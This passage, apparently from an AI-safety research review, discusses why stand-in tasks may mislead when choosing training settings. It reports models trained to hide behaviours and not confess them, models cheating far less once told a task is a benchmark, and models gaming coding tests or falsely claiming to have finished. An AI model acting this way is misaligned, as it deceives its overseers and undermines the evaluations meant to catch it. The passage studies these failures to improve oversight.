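Passing the check becomes weaker evidence as the search gets larger. If the check detects 80% of bad settings and the team tries 100 bad ones, about 20 will pass. A search that uses the check's result to choose what to try next could find many more bad settings that pass.

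### Stand-in tasks can have different errors

The most obvious objection to the protocol is that the stand-in tasks may differ from the target in the way that matters. Sheshadri and colleagues had this problem when developing tools for their AI investigator. They used two methods to train models not to confess their hidden behaviours, and tuned the tools on 12 models trained with one of these methods. The other method, KTO, also penalizes example confessions, which makes the behaviours harder to uncover.

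The best tool has the target model continue many pieces of text outside the usual chat format. It raised the investigator's success rate across all 56 models from 35.5% to 58.0%. But almost none of this gain came from the hardest group, which had learned their behaviours from example conversations and then been trained with KTO. On those models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it. A team that tested only on the easier models would have badly overestimated how much the tools help.

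The failure depended more on how a model had learned its behaviour than on whether the researchers had tuned their tools on models trained with the same method not to confess. On models that had learned their behaviours from written descriptions, the best tool worked almost as well after KTO training (82.6%) as after the other method (86.6%).

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types of model, since nobody knows which type future models will resemble. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) likewise warns that its mathematical guarantees depend on the tasks researchers choose, and that many near-duplicate tasks may leave important requirements untested. For example, if four stand-in tasks predict the target with errors that have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them is about as informative as having 1.2 independent tasks.

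A team can therefore learn more from a few very different tasks than from many similar ones. It can also add likely difficulties, as Canavan and colleagues did when they put a professor's opinion into mathematics problems, but only those that somebody has thought of.

### Models can recognize tests

A model might behave differently on a stand-in task because it recognizes the task as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use when asked. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. These results don't show whether models recognize tests unprompted or act on that recognition.

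Some models behave differently when told they are being tested. In a tentative experiment on one artificial task, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

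Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong tended to do worst in tests compared with real use.

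Recognizing a test can distort the choice between settings only if it changes their scores by different amounts. Suppose a model trained with setting X cheats in 7% of runs when it recognizes a test and 34% otherwise, while one trained with Y cheats in 20% either way. The protocol would choose X, even though the model trained with it cheats more often in real use. Leaving out one task at a time wouldn't help if the model recognizes all of them as tests.

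One remedy is to test each setting with and without signs that the model is being tested, and to reject settings where its behaviour changes a lot. The line about a benchmark is one such sign. Developers can also compare test results with real use, as OpenAI has started to do. They need to measure how much noticing a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often models notice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported how often but not how much. In 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made, but Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

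These remedies are incomplete. Some tests involve high-stakes situations that models don't yet face in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that a model in such a situation could reasonably suspect that it is being tested, however realistic the details are. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the problem. If a model's behavior can depend on any feature that is more common in tests than elsewhere, a finite set of tests can't establish how it behaves when that feature is missing. Removing known signs of a test makes it harder for a model to recognize one, but the team can't be sure it has found them all.

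### Failures may go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues raise a more general problem, which remains even if models never try to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents helps produce evidence about whether the next one is secretly pursuing its own goals. People, and later the agents themselves, combine this evidence into an overall estimate of the risk.

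The plan could fail if researchers draw a wrong conclusion from a study and reviewers miss the error. For example, the researchers might overestimate how much good results on an honesty test show about real use.

The estimate can also be wrong when every study is sound. Suppose a team starts with even odds that a new model is dangerous, and ten studies each find a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of danger is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and together amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are 2 to 1 and the chance of danger is 33%. The team may not know which calculation is right, because the studies may share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

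In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because deploying a dangerous model could be what exposes the error. Their argument is strongest for failures that are both hard to see and impossible to undo. It applies less when a grader wrongly approves a program that soon crashes, because the team will find out and can correct its choice of settings.

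The argument also applies to the last step of the protocol. A team can measure how well a setting chosen on some stand-in tasks works on another stand-in task, but not how well it works on the real task, which nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict the result, or make the real task easier to judge, for instance by splitting it into parts that people can check. Neither solution is ready, and judgements about the parts are hard to combine when their errors are correlated.

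They cite evidence that current models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Researchers could count these failures because they knew in advance that no honest solution existed.

A team could get similar labels for its own target domain. It might not know whether a million-line program is correct, but it could insert a fault and know that the changed program is wrong. It could reject any setting whose grader often approves such programs. This test covers only faults that people know how to insert, and a grader that detects 95% of those may still miss most others. If a single missed fault could cause irreversible harm, the safest choice may be to use none of the settings.
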